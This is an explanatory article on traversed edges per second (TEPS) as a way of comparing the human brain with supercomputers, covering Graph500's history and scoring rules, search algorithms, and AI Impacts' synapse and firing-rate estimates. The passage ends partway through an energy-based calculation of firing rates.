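# Traversed edges per second as a measure for comparing brains and supercomputers

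## Graphs, neurons and why anyone counts traversals

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a unit of computer performance. A machine searches a very large network, and its score is the number of links in the part it searched divided by the seconds the search took. Graph500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers that began in 2010, uses this score. In May 2015, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano applied the unit to the human brain as part of a research project called AI Impacts. They reasoned that the brain is also a network, with signals constantly crossing its links, so estimating the number of links and how often signals cross them would measure the brain's internal traffic in the same unit as a supercomputer's score.

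### A brain drawn as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of links between pairs of them, called edges. Only the pattern of links matters, so moving the points around on the page doesn't change the graph. Kogge draws a small graph with eight numbered vertices in *Performance Analysis of a Large Memory Application on Multiple Architectures*. Someone who starts at vertex 1 and follows edges can reach 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9 but not 7 or 8, because no chain of edges leads there. Following an edge from one vertex to the next is called a traversal.

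A neuron is a nerve cell that sends signals to other cells. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down a long fibre, the axon, which branches and ends on other neurons. The signal passes to the next neuron at a junction called a synapse, usually through a chemical.

In a graph of a brain, each neuron is a vertex and each synapse is an edge. For example, in a graph of four neurons, A might have synapses onto B and C, which each have one synapse onto D. If A fires once, its spike arrives at two synapses, so two edges carry a signal. If B then fires and C stays silent, the edge from B to D also carries a signal, bringing the total to two spikes and three edges used. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and the brain's TEPS figure is an estimate of the number of synaptic events per second in the whole brain. A real neuron has thousands of synapses,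 so synaptic events outnumber spikes by a factor of thousands.

Researchers have drawn such a graph for a small piece of human brain tissue. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes the piece as half the size of a grain of rice, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. The data took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Nobody has mapped a whole human brain this way, so its total number of edges has to be estimated.

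Much coarser brain graphs do cover the whole organ. The PIT Bioinformatics Group computes them from MRI scans, with about 1,000 vertices that each represent a region of the brain. Each edge combines an unknown number of nerve fibres, so detail is lost. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) points out that two brains could have the same region-level graph even if a signal from region A to region B must pass through a different number of neurons in each. Counting synaptic events requires a graph whose vertices are single neurons, and from here on "the brain as a graph" means a graph of this kind.

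### Arithmetic and moving data

Before a computer can add two numbers, it has to fetch them, perhaps from memory on the same chip or over a cable from another cabinet. The usual measure of a supercomputer, floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), counts only the arithmetic, not this data movement. The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, uses the FLOPS a machine sustains on Linpack, a program that solves a large, dense system of linear equations. Kogge reports the objections that Linpack is too regular and too heavy in arithmetic, and that it ignores the size of the data when comparing machines. In real scientific programs, floating-point work is a much smaller share of the total, and more of the effort goes into working out addresses and reading memory.

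The difficulty of moving data depends on the problem. Richard Murphy, a computer architect at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explained the difference in the HPCwire interview *Graph 500 Takes Aim at a New Kind of HPC* (2010). A typical physics simulation divides space into cubes, and each cube exchanges data with its neighbours across their shared faces. The programmer can keep neighbouring cubes close together in the machine, a property called locality. A search through a large irregular graph has little locality, because the next vertex may be anywhere. The machine has to sustain a great many small, nearly random requests to distant memory, and it does little with the data beyond simple comparisons. Kogge found that on a machine made of many separate computers, messages spend much more time in transit than the computers spend on the work those messages trigger.

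Two tests that the Top500's organisers run on the same machines indicate roughly how large the gap is. One is Linpack, and the other is HPCG, which works on sparse matrices (mostly zeros) and so reads memory far more often for each operation. In the November 2026 list the leading machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS) on Linpack and 22.00 petaflops (22 × 10^15) on HPCG, or one per cent of its Linpack score, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The most powerful newcomer, Hanggang in South Korea, reached 342.6 petaflops on Linpack and 4.29 petaflops on HPCG, or about 1.3 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). HPCG is not a graph search, so these percentages do not carry over to TEPS, but they show that a machine's headline FLOPS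 can be a hundred times what it delivers when fetching data limits its speed.

Graph500 and the Top500 also rank machines differently. Mynavi News (2019), covering the Graph500 session at that year's ISC supercomputing conference, reported that Japan's K computer ranked first on Graph500 but 20th in the Top500. ABCI, then the highest-ranked Japanese machine in the Top500, was 22nd on Graph500.

### How Graph500 began

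Graph500 started over dinner at the 2009 Supercomputing conference. Several diners contributed a few dollars to register a web address, Murphy told HPCwire, and the group then recruited colleagues to form an international steering committee of more than 30 people. Sandia led the effort and paid for the reference programs. Murphy and three Sandia colleagues presented the plan to a users' group of the computer maker Cray on 5 May 2010. The organisers announced it to the wider field at a conference a few weeks later and published the first list on 17 November.

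Murphy and others on the committee expected problems built on large, irregular data sets to overtake physics simulation as the main use of supercomputers within a decade, and they thought manufacturers were designing machines for the wrong test. In insideHPC's *Really Fast or Really Productive* (2012), he described a "tremendous imbalance" between how well computers calculated and how well they moved data. Energy was also a concern, because studies of the next generation of machines had concluded that moving data would use more power than computing with it. The Top500's public ranking had led manufacturers to compete, and the committee hoped a new ranking would do the same.

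The organisers wanted to supplement the Top500, not replace it. Murphy said in Sandia National Laboratories' *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (2010) that Linpack "doesn't measure performance for the applications we need", so another, "hopefully complementary" test was necessary. The first list had nine computers, and a year later it had 50, according to R&D World. Intrepid, an IBM machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, took first place using only a fifth of its nodes, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF's Intrepid Ranked 1 Graph 500 List*.

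The first Graph 500 list ranked entries by the size of the graph and then by time; ranking by TEPS began only with the list of November 2011. *Introducing the Graph 500*, the slides of the May talk by Murphy, Wheeler and colleagues, proposes a different unit, "Graph Operations Per Second", to make results from machines of different sizes comparable. It calls this a really hard problem that the organisers might well leave alone. The unit that AI Impacts later borrowed was a convention that a committee had adopted, after some hesitation, for comparing computers on one prescribed task.

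### The brain among the data sets

The human brain was part of Graph500 from the start, though in a different role from the one AI Impacts later gave it. The organisers named five fields that needed fast graph search: cybersecurity, medical records, data enrichment (such as tracking the world's shipping), social networks and what they called symbolic networks. The May 2010 slides by Murphy and colleagues give one example of a symbolic network, the human brain, with 25 billion neurons and more than 7,000 connections per neuron. The same figures were still on a slide at the 2019 conference session that Mynavi News covered.

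Twenty-five billion neurons is too low for a whole brain, which has about 86 billion according to the PIT Bioinformatics Group. In November 2010, both Murphy's interview and Sandia's announcement gave the 25 billion as the figure for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which makes more sense, but the 2019 slide used "brain" again. Multiplying 25 billion by the number of connections per neuron gives about 1.75 × 10^14 connections, just under the 1.8 × 10^14 synapses that AI Impacts used as its lowest figure in 2015. The organisers' slide and AI Impacts therefore roughly agree on the number of edges, though they differ widely on the number of vertices.

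A brain can have far more edges than a benchmark graph that has more vertices. Intrepid won the first Graph500 list with a graph of 2^36 vertices (about 69 billion), well over twice the number of neurons on the organisers' slide. But Graph500 graphs have only 16 edges per vertex, so Intrepid's had about 1.1 trillion edges, and the brain on the slide has about 160 times as many.

Murphy used the brain to explain to HPCwire why such problems are hard. A single neuron, he guessed, holds only 5 or 6 bits of information, but that information spreads to thousands of other neurons in a structure of billions, so most of the work is in moving information rather than computing with it. This is close to the later idea of measuring a brain by its traffic, but the organisers treated the brain as a data set that a computer might one day have to store and search, and they gave it no score in their slides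 or interviews. AI Impacts later treated the brain as the computer to be measured.

### The proposal of May 2015

AI Impacts published *Brain performance in TEPS* on 6 May 2015 and a shorter post, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015), a day later. The project wanted to judge when computer hardware could do what the brain does, given the right software. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had already estimated how much computation a brain performs and drawn conclusions about when machines would match it. Grace argued that communication could be just as important as computation, since it often limits large computers and might well limit the brain.

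Communication also looked easier to count than computation. Counting a brain's operations requires knowing what an operation is in a brain, and nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. Spikes are distinct events that seem to carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and according to AI Impacts their information content is relatively easy to quantify. But how often synapses actually pass on spikes had proved too hard to find out, so Grace used the rate at which neurons fire as a stand-in.

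Another attraction of using TEPS was that nobody seemed to have done it. Grace told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks repeated in ScienceAlert's *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers*, that the method gave a "relatively independent estimate" of what brain-like hardware would cost. Rough estimates become more believable when they rest on different assumptions and still agree. How independent the TEPS estimate is depends on which estimate it is compared with. An estimate of computation that also starts from the number of synapses and their firing rates will share any error in those numbers with the TEPS figure, so agreement between the two would prove little. The case for measuring communication separately does not depend on this independence. Joseph Carlsmith, in a later report on the brain's computing power on Coefficient Giving's site, estimates FLOPS and warns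 that a computer able to match the brain's performance would also have to meet other constraints, including memory and the speed of access to it.

AI Impacts gave one more reason: engineers can design a chip that does one kind of calculation far faster than a general-purpose computer, and a forecast based on ordinary computers would then predict too late a date. The project expected custom hardware to speed up communication much less, but said it had not investigated the question, so this is the least supported of its reasons.

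The estimate for the human brain was 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, compared with 2.3 × 10^13 for Sequoia, the IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that led Graph500 at the time. ScienceAlert took its headline from the top of that range, where the brain is nearly thirty times as fast as Sequoia. At the bottom of the range, Sequoia is slightly faster.

Either reading assumes that a spike arriving at a synapse involves the same work as traversing an edge in a Graph500 search, which nobody had tested. It is also unclear what a machine with a matching score could do. AI Impacts treated the figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of connections and spikes, so a computer could reach it and still be too slow for the simulation. A computer fast enough to run the simulation might be much larger, or much smaller, than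 one that performs the brain's functions in some other way.

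## How the Graph500 benchmark produces a score

*Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which the committee revised in 2017. A run consists of making a random graph, storing it, searching it from 64 starting points, checking each search and averaging the speeds, in traversed edges per second. The number of edges comes from the list that defines the graph, and the benchmark measures only time during the search.

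### Making the graph

Whoever runs the benchmark chooses a single number, the scale s. The graph then has N = 2^s vertices and 16N edges, so raising the scale by one doubles its size. The standard sizes range from "toy" at scale 26 (67 million vertices and 17 gigabytes of data) to "huge" at scale 42 (4.4 trillion vertices and 1.1 petabytes), and entrants can also use scales in between. Japan's K computer ran at scale 40, and its successor Fugaku ran at 41.

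A program called a Kronecker generator then draws the edges one at a time. Picture a square table with a row and a column for every vertex, in which a mark in row i and column j stands for an edge between i and j. The generator divides the table into quarters and picks one at random, with these probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Bottom | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The generator divides the chosen quarter in the same way and picks again, repeating until a single cell remains. With eight vertices, numbered 0 to 7, this takes three picks. For example, picking the top left quarter first leaves rows 0 to 3 and columns 0 to 3. Picking the top right next leaves rows 0 and 1 and columns 2 and 3. Picking the bottom right last leaves row 1, column 3, so the new edge joins vertices 1 and 3. At Fugaku's scale, each edge takes 41 picks.

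The unequal probabilities create hubs. Each pick has a 76 per cent chance of choosing the upper half, so in the eight-vertex table an edge lands in row 0 with probability 0.76³, or about 0.44, and in row 7 with probability 0.24³, or about 0.014. Row 0 therefore gets about 32 times as many edges as row 7, and this ratio grows with each extra pick. Nakao, Ueno and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of the Supercomputer Fugaku for Breadth-First Search in Graph500 Benchmark*, describe the result as scale-free, meaning that some vertices have many edges while most have few. Social networks have a similar pattern.

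At this point the graph still has a lot of locality, because the hubs all have low numbers and a program could store them together. The generator removes this locality by giving every vertex a new random number and then shuffling the list of edges. According to Mynavi News, the next vertex or edge may then be on any of the nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

### Storing, searching and checking

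The machine receives only the shuffled list and has to convert it into a form it can search, such as a list of neighbours for each vertex. The program may use any format, but it can't change the graph once the searches begin. Entrants have to measure and report how long the conversion takes, but this time does not enter the TEPS score.

A Graph500 score measures how fast a machine searches a graph that is already in memory, in the format that suits the machine best. It excludes the time taken to build the graph, which can be much longer than the searches. In the June 2019 list, the K computer took 609 seconds to build its graph, about half a second for a single search and about 36 seconds for all 64 searches. If the score had counted the time for building the graph and searching it once, it would have been about 29 GTEPS instead of 31,302.

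The benchmark picks the 64 starting vertices at random from those linked to at least one other vertex. The program must search from them one at a time and can't carry anything over between searches. In each search it finds the neighbours of the starting vertex, then the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. The vertices found in the latest round are called the frontier. For each vertex it reaches, the program records the vertex it came from, called the parent, and it outputs the complete list of parents. The clock starts just before the program visits the starting vertex and stops when the output is in memory.

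An untimed check follows each search. Nobody has a known right answer for a graph with trillions of edges, so the check tests the result for inconsistencies. The parents must form a tree without loops, a real edge must join each vertex to its parent, and the tree must include every vertex reachable from the start. No edge may join vertices whose distances from the start differ by more than one step, since that would mean the program had missed a shorter path. These conditions apply only to the finished tree, so a program can pass regardless of how many edges it examined to build it.

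### The formula on seven edges

The score for one search is

TEPS = m / t

where t is the time in seconds and m is the number of undirected edges in the component searched. An undirected edge is one that the program can follow either way.

For example, suppose a graph has seven vertices and seven edges: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–5, 3–5, 4–5 and 6–7. A search from vertex 1 finds 2, 3 and 4 in the first round and 5 in the second. It can't reach 6 or 7, so the edge between them doesn't count, and m, the number of edges counted, is 6. If the search takes one microsecond, the score is 6 million TEPS.

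Now suppose that a second search, from vertex 5, covers the same six edges in three microseconds, so its score is 2 million TEPS. Over both searches, the machine covered 12 edges in four microseconds, or 3 million per second. The harmonic mean of the two scores gives this figure, while the ordinary average gives 4 million, which is too high. The harmonic mean is the number of searches divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their speeds, here 2 / (1/6 + 1/2) = 3, in millions of TEPS. The rules use it because TEPS is a rate.

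Fugaku's record run, which first topped the list in November 2020, used a graph of 2.2 trillion vertices and 35.2 trillion edges. RIKEN's *Supercomputer Fugaku takes first place in the Graph 500* (2021) gives a harmonic mean time of 0.34 seconds. Dividing edges by time gives about 103 trillion TEPS, or 103,000 GTEPS, which matches the published 102,955. Using the total edge count works because nearly all the edges belong to one giant component.

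The sample code that Bader and colleagues supply calculates m after the search, from the original list of edges. It counts how many times the vertices reached by the search appear in the list, then halves the total. The generator produces some duplicate edges and some edges from a vertex to itself. A program may discard these while building the graph, but they still count towards m, so the score can include a few edges that are no longer in the machine's copy of the graph. Edges that are in the graph but that the program never examines make a much bigger difference to the score.

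### How a search skips edges

A conventional search is top-down, meaning that the program checks all the neighbours of each vertex in the frontier. In the seven-edge graph, it first checks the three neighbours of vertex 1. It then checks both neighbours of 2, 3 and 4, for six more checks. Three of these lead back to vertex 1, one discovers vertex 5, and two reach vertex 5 again. Last, it checks the three neighbours of 5 and finds nothing new. Only four of the 12 checks, two for each of the six edges, discover a new vertex.

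In *Direction-Optimizing Breadth-First Search*, Beamer, Asanović and Patterson (2012) combined this method with one that works in the opposite direction. In a bottom-up round, the program checks each unvisited vertex for a neighbour in the frontier. As soon as it finds one, it records that neighbour as the vertex's parent and moves on to the next vertex.

On the seven-edge graph, the program starts top-down and finds vertices 2, 3 and 4 with three checks. It then switches direction. For vertex 5, it checks neighbour 2, finds it in the frontier and stops, so it never looks at the edges 3–5 and 4–5. It also checks vertices 6 and 7, but their only neighbours are each other, so it reaches neither. A last round repeats those two checks, finds nothing new and ends the search. The program has made eight checks instead of 12. Its score is still calculated with m = 6, although it has looked at only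 four of the six edges that count, plus the edge 6–7, which doesn't.

Bottom-up rounds are wasteful at the start, when the frontier is so small that most vertices have no neighbour in it. They are more efficient in the middle of the search, when the frontier is large and the first few checks usually succeed. Kogge, in *Graph Exploration and Breadth First Search*, describes the basic rule as switching to bottom-up when the edges leaving the frontier outnumber the edges into unvisited vertices. In the small graph this happens after the first round, when six edges leave the frontier and five lead into unvisited vertices. For large graphs, Beamer recommends switching sooner, when the frontier has more than a fourteenth as many edges as the unvisited vertices, and switching back when the frontier falls below a twenty-fourth of all vertices. Fugaku's program uses this hybrid method, as do virtually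 all modern programs, according to Kogge.

Beamer and colleagues report that bottom-up search can "dramatically reduce the number of edges examined". The benchmark's rules limit this saving by requiring every vertex the program reaches to have a parent joined to it by a real edge. The program must therefore examine at least one edge for each vertex it discovers. The toy search happened to achieve this minimum among the edges that count, examining four to discover four vertices. A Graph500 graph has 16 edges per vertex, so a search that achieved the minimum would examine at most about one in sixteen of the edges in its score. On Fugaku's graph, that would be at most 2.2 trillion edges, compared with the 35.2 trillion in the formula. Real searches examine more than the minimum because top-down rounds check every edge of the vertices they search from and some bottom-up checks fail.

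The word "traversed" is therefore not entirely literal. TEPS measures how quickly a machine finishes searching a graph with m edges, whether or not it follows all of them. The rules explicitly call TEPS a "normalized performance rate" and allow any search method that produces a correct tree. This is a sensible way to compare computers on a fixed task, since a program that avoids needless work finishes sooner. The score is misleading only when someone reads it as a number of events per second, as a comparison with spikes in the brain requires.

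### How far software moves the score

A computer's score can depend heavily on its search program. The K computer entered the list in June 2013 with 5,524 GTEPS and left it after June 2019 with 31,302, about 5.7 times as much on the same machine. Mynavi News credits the increase to Katsuki Fujisawa's group at Kyushu University, which kept improving the algorithm and tuning the code.

The rise was less smooth than those two scores suggest. In November 2016 Kyushu University (2016) published a score of 38,621 GTEPS for the K computer, and RIKEN's *K computer remains world champion of the Graph500 ranking* (2018) gave the same number. By June 2019 the score had fallen by 19 per cent, although the machine had not become slower. RIKEN's *スーパーコンピュータ「京」が Graph500 において 9 期連続で世界第１位を獲得* (2019), a Japanese press release, explains that both numbers describe the same record from July 2015. The higher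 number uses the median time of 0.45 seconds, and the lower one uses the harmonic mean of 0.56 seconds, which Graph500 had by then made standard.

The organisers seem to have corrected their old lists as well. An archived Graph500 list whose newest machines date from 2016 now shows the K computer at 31,302, but Kyushu University published a score of 38,621 that year. The other four machines in the university's top five have the same scores in both places. Anyone comparing K scores from different sources could easily mistake this change in the average used for a change in the computer's speed.

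The gain since 2013 is also uncertain, because the earlier score of 5,524 GTEPS may have been a median. If so, it should be compared with the later median of 38,621, and the K computer became seven times as fast. Some of the gain may also have come from using more of the machine. RIKEN reports 17,977 GTEPS in June 2014 and says the speed then nearly doubled, after changes to the algorithm that let the program use the whole system efficiently. Even so, one computer's score rose several-fold in two years, which is enough to affect any claim about when hardware reached a given level of TEPS.

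A high rank depends partly on having a good program, and the same program can be used on different machines. The group behind the K computer and Fugaku published its code, and according to RIKEN, four of the supercomputers in the July 2021 top ten used it.

### What slows a search down

Arithmetic speed hardly affects a Graph500 score. When Nakao and colleagues switched off one of the two floating-point units in each of Fugaku's processor cores, the search ran just as fast and used less electricity. Edges per second per watt rose by 27 to 35 per cent across the settings they tried.

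Comparing Fugaku with the K computer suggests that the network is a major limit on TEPS. Each Fugaku node can do 26 times as much arithmetic per second as a K node and can read its own memory 16 times as fast. Yet in a run at the K computer's scale, each Fugaku node reached 770 million TEPS, only about twice the 377 million of a K node. A Fugaku node can also send data into the network twice as fast as a K node. Nakao and colleagues think this explains much of the result, though they also blame the way their program fetched data from distant parts of the same chip.

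The cost of communication grows with the machine. They ran the search on a sixteenth of Fugaku, on a quarter and on the whole system, and enlarged the graph in proportion so that each node always had the same amount of data:

| Nodes | Scale | GTEPS | GTEPS per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,936 | 37 | 13,738 | 1.38 |
| 39,744 | 39 | 38,749 | 0.97 |
| 158,976 | 41 | 102,956 | 0.65 |

Increasing the number of nodes sixteenfold raised the score only 7.5-fold. On the larger systems, the program spent a greater share of its time sending messages and waiting.

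Nodes wait because the work is uneven. All of them have to finish a round before the next begins, so one overloaded node holds up the rest. Hubs cause the same problem inside a node, where many threads (streams of instructions that run side by side) share the work. If one thread gets a hub with a vast number of edges, the others soon run out of work. The Fugaku program deals with this by dividing a hub's edges among several threads.

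Memory is the other constraint. To speed up its scattered reads, Fugaku's program renumbers the vertices on each node so that those with the most links, which it reads most often, sit together. This restores some of the locality that the shuffle removed, and the rules allow it because it happens while the machine builds the graph. A more compact format also cut the storage in one test from 3,068 to 1,274 megabytes. A graph that doesn't fit in main memory can be kept in permanent memory, but this is much slower. In a run on the June 2019 Graph500 list, Sierra, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, used permanent memory to handle a graph of scale 42 and scored 67 GTEPS on 2,048 nodes.

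The chip maker NVIDIA addressed the communication problem in its 2025 run, using 8,192 of its H100 graphics processors (GPUs) in a Dallas data centre belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. It searched a graph of the same scale as Fugaku's at 410 trillion TEPS (410,000 GTEPS), or about 0.09 seconds per search.

The method relies on active messages. When a processor finds an edge to a vertex whose record is in another node's memory, it sends that node a short instruction, such as to record a parent if the vertex has none yet, instead of fetching the record. The program can bundle many of these small messages into one large one, which uses the network better. Programmers had already used active messages on ordinary processors (CPUs), which can send them from a few hundred threads at once. According to NVIDIA, its new software lets hundreds of thousands of GPU threads send them to the network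 card at the same time without going through a CPU.

The run also needed only a little over 1,000 nodes because each held about eight GPUs, and Fugaku's results show how much speed a search can lose when it is spread over many nodes. NVIDIA does not separate the effect of the messaging from the effects of using fewer nodes and faster GPU memory. NVIDIA is a vendor describing its own success, so its account is better evidence of how the program works than of why it won.

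### One algorithm and one kind of graph

Scott Beamer and his co-authors later created a broader set of graph tests, the GAP Benchmark Suite. They object that Graph500 relies on one algorithm and one synthetic graph. Graph500's organisers have since partly addressed the first objection by adding a second test in 2017, in which edges have different lengths and the program must find the shortest route to every vertex. It had 22 entries by June 2019, according to Mynavi News. But both tests use the same graph generator, and the scores that people quote, including every one in this section, still come from breadth-first search.

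High scores depend partly on the choice of graph. Beamer and colleagues explain that their direction-switching method is advantageous for low-diameter graphs, in which a few steps lead from any vertex to any other. Kronecker graphs have a low diameter because of their hubs. In a road network, a junction has only a few neighbours, and crossing the country takes thousands of steps. The frontier never includes much of the network at once, so the program would have little reason to switch direction and would skip few edges. The same machine could therefore get a far lower score on a road network.

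Applying a Graph500 score to a different graph is risky. NVIDIA claims that its system could search a network in which everyone on Earth has 150 friends, with 1.2 trillion links in all, in about three milliseconds. That time is the number of links divided by the record speed, which assumes that the speed would stay the same on a graph with a thirtieth as many edges and no hubs. On such a graph, each of the machine's nodes would have much less work per round but would still have to wait for messages to arrive. The 1.2 trillion figure also counts every friendship twice, once for each friend, which Graph500 would not do.

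A machine can get a high score on a small graph. On the June 2019 Graph500 list, a single computer with two GPUs ranked 41st with 257 GTEPS on a graph of scale 20, which has about a million vertices. Intrepid, the winner of the first list, ranked 66th with 81 GTEPS on a graph 32,768 times as large. Bader and colleagues put the largest possible problem ahead of the shortest time in their list of goals, but the ranking by TEPS depends only on speed.

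Some entries are hard to believe. The same list has a cluster of 32 Raspberry Pi 2 boards, cheap computers for hobbyists and schools, from a summer programme for high-school students in Texas. Its listed score is 35.8 GTEPS, almost half of Intrepid's, although its network runs at 100 megabits per second. Someone may have written billions instead of millions. A second entry from the same programme has nearly the same score and a note that validation was switched off, although the rules require a check after every search.

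## How the brain's figure is calculated

AI Impacts calculated the brain's TEPS figure with the formula

TEPS = S × r

where S is the number of synapses and r is the mean number of spikes per second arriving at each one. Whether the product deserves the name TEPS is a separate question. For r, AI Impacts substituted the mean firing rate of neurons. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the low and high ends are

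1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS

3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The high end is about 36 times the low end, because the firing rate contributes a factor of 20 and the synapse count a factor of 1.8. A copy of the page on the project's wiki, which AI Impacts last updated in December 2020, has the same result.

AI Impacts treated the synapse count in one part of the brain as exact. Its range for the whole brain's count therefore covers only the uncertainty in extrapolating from that part, so the number of synapses may not be the better-known input, even though it looks like it.

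### Counting synapses in five brains

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the number of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, at 1.4 × 10^14, or 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. The neuron count and the synapses per neuron come from a 2005 journal article by D. Drachman. According to BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, Drachman took them from *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003), which gives a total of about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. AI Impacts said it had not investigated the studies behind the number.

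*Stereology of Neuronal Connections* (Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues, 2003) describes in detail the count that Pakkenberg also worked on. The researchers examined the brains of five young men, average age 22, with no history of brain disease. Stereology means estimating quantities in a solid object from thin slices of it, and here it took three steps.

To find the volume of the neocortex, the researchers cut each hemisphere into slices about 7 millimetres thick and laid a transparent grid over them. They multiplied the number of grid points that fell on cortex by the area per point and the thickness of a slice, which gave an average volume of 590 cubic centimetres per brain.

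They then took small blocks of tissue at random from the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital regions, so that every synapse in the neocortex had the same chance of selection. Earlier researchers had tended to pick tissue that looked typical or photographed well, and a count from such tissue is a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

Finally, they photographed pairs of neighbouring sections, each 50 to 90 nanometres thick, under an electron microscope and counted only the synapses that appeared in one section but not the next. A synapse of any size disappears only once in a given direction, so this rule gives large and small ones equal weight. Counting every synapse visible in a single section would favour large ones, because they extend through more sections.

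The result was 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre, after correcting for the 22 per cent loss of tissue volume during preparation. Multiplying this density by the total volume gives 1.65 × 10^14 synapses, or about 6,940 per neuron. Estimates for the five brains ranged from 1.30 to 1.93 × 10^14. Tang and colleagues counted only about 288 synapses per brain, so each one represented roughly 570 billion. They put the sampling error for a single brain at 14 per cent, nearly as large as the 16 per cent variation between brains, so the five men's actual totals may have differed less than the estimates.

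### From the neocortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts knew of no convincing estimate of synapse density outside the cortex, so it scaled up the neocortical count of 1.4 × 10^14 in two ways. The neocortex has about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, which gives a multiplier of about 1.3. It uses about 44 per cent of the brain's energy, which gives 2.3. The synapse count ranges from 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 entirely because of these two multipliers.

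The volume figure is doubtful. It goes back to a 1981 measurement of 1,006.5 cubic centimetres for the neocortex, far above the 590 that Tang and colleagues found. They also measured about 475 cubic centimetres of white matter, the bundles of long fibres beneath the cortex, in a separate group of young women. The two volumes add up to about 1,065, so the 1981 figure probably includes white matter, which has very few synapses. If so, the 80 per cent is a poor guide to where synapses are, and the multiplier of 1.3 has little support.

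Brain scans may not be a reliable way to measure synapse density. Some scans use a radioactive tracer that binds to SV2A, a protein found at synapses, and researchers often read the signal as a measure of synapse density. But *SV2A is expressed in synapse subpopulations in mouse and human brain* reports that only some synapses have the protein, so a region with a weak signal could have more synapses without SV2A rather than fewer synapses overall.

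### What newer microscopes find

Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) used electron microscopy to make a three-dimensional map of the rice-grain fragment mentioned earlier, published in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the fragment from a patient's temporal lobe to reach the source of their epilepsy. Its 150 million synapses fill about one cubic millimetre, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, so their density is roughly half of Tang's. Software identified the synapses. The preprint, *A connectomic study of a petascale fragment of human cerebral cortex*, reported 130 million and acknowledged that the automated tracing of cells was incomplete.

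The fragment can also give a higher total. It has only about 16,000 neurons, so it has more than 9,000 synapses per neuron, compared with Tang's 6,940. Multiplying that ratio by 20 billion neurons gives about 1.9 × 10^14 synapses for the neocortex, while multiplying the fragment's synapse density by the neocortex's volume gives 0.9 × 10^14. One sample of this size is too little to show which estimate is closer to the true number.

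Smaller blocks checked by experts give much higher synapse densities. Cano-Astorga, Merchan-Perez and DeFelipe (2026), in *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, compared tissue from eight epilepsy patients. They report 580 to 770 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the five whose temporal cortex looked normal, and 330 to 410 million in the other three, whose tissue had starchy deposits and neuron loss. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* covers the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Its counts for the upper layers work out to about 460 to 520 million per cubic millimetre.

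Both sets of measurements are of neuropil, the mesh of fibres and synapses between cell bodies. Cell bodies and blood vessels take up part of the cortex, so applying these densities to its whole volume overestimates the total. The next table still applies every density to the whole volume, using Tang's figure of 590 cubic centimetres, so that the sources can be compared. It also includes an older count from *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979).

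| Source | Tissue | Synapses per mm³ | Total if the whole neocortex were like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | Temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | 1.5 × 10^8 | 0.9 × 10^14 |
| Tang and colleagues | Random samples of the whole neocortex | 2.8 × 10^8 | 1.65 × 10^14 |
| *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* | Entorhinal cortex, upper layers | 4.6–5.2 × 10^8 | 2.7–3.1 × 10^14 |
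| Cano-Astorga and colleagues | Temporal cortex, third layer | 5.8–7.7 × 10^8 | 3.4–4.5 × 10^14 |
| *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* | Frontal cortex, third layer | 11 × 10^8 | 6.5 × 10^14 |

The 1979 count is the easiest to discount, because it was based on the outlines of synapses in single sections, a method that favours large synapses. The gap between Tang and Cano-Astorga is harder to explain. Tang's tissue came from autopsies, sometimes more than two days after death, while surgeons put the epilepsy samples straight into fixative. But *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex* (Glausier, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues, 2024) found that synapses in autopsy tissue closely matched those in experimental tissue without postmortem effects. Tang's is the only count in the table that sampled the whole neocortex. The other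 counts suggest that it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a wider range than AI Impacts gives for synapses.

### How often neurons can afford to fire

AI Impacts' range for firing rates comes mainly from Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*. When a neuron fires, charged atoms flow through its membrane and those of the neurons it signals to. The cells then spend energy pumping them back, in the form of a fuel molecule called ATP. Lennie estimated how much ATP the neocortex has available for spikes and divided it by the cost of one spike:

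1. Brain scans show that resting cortex uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 of ATP, so 475 grams of neocortex use 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute.
2. A drug that stops the pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps use 1.7 × 10^21.
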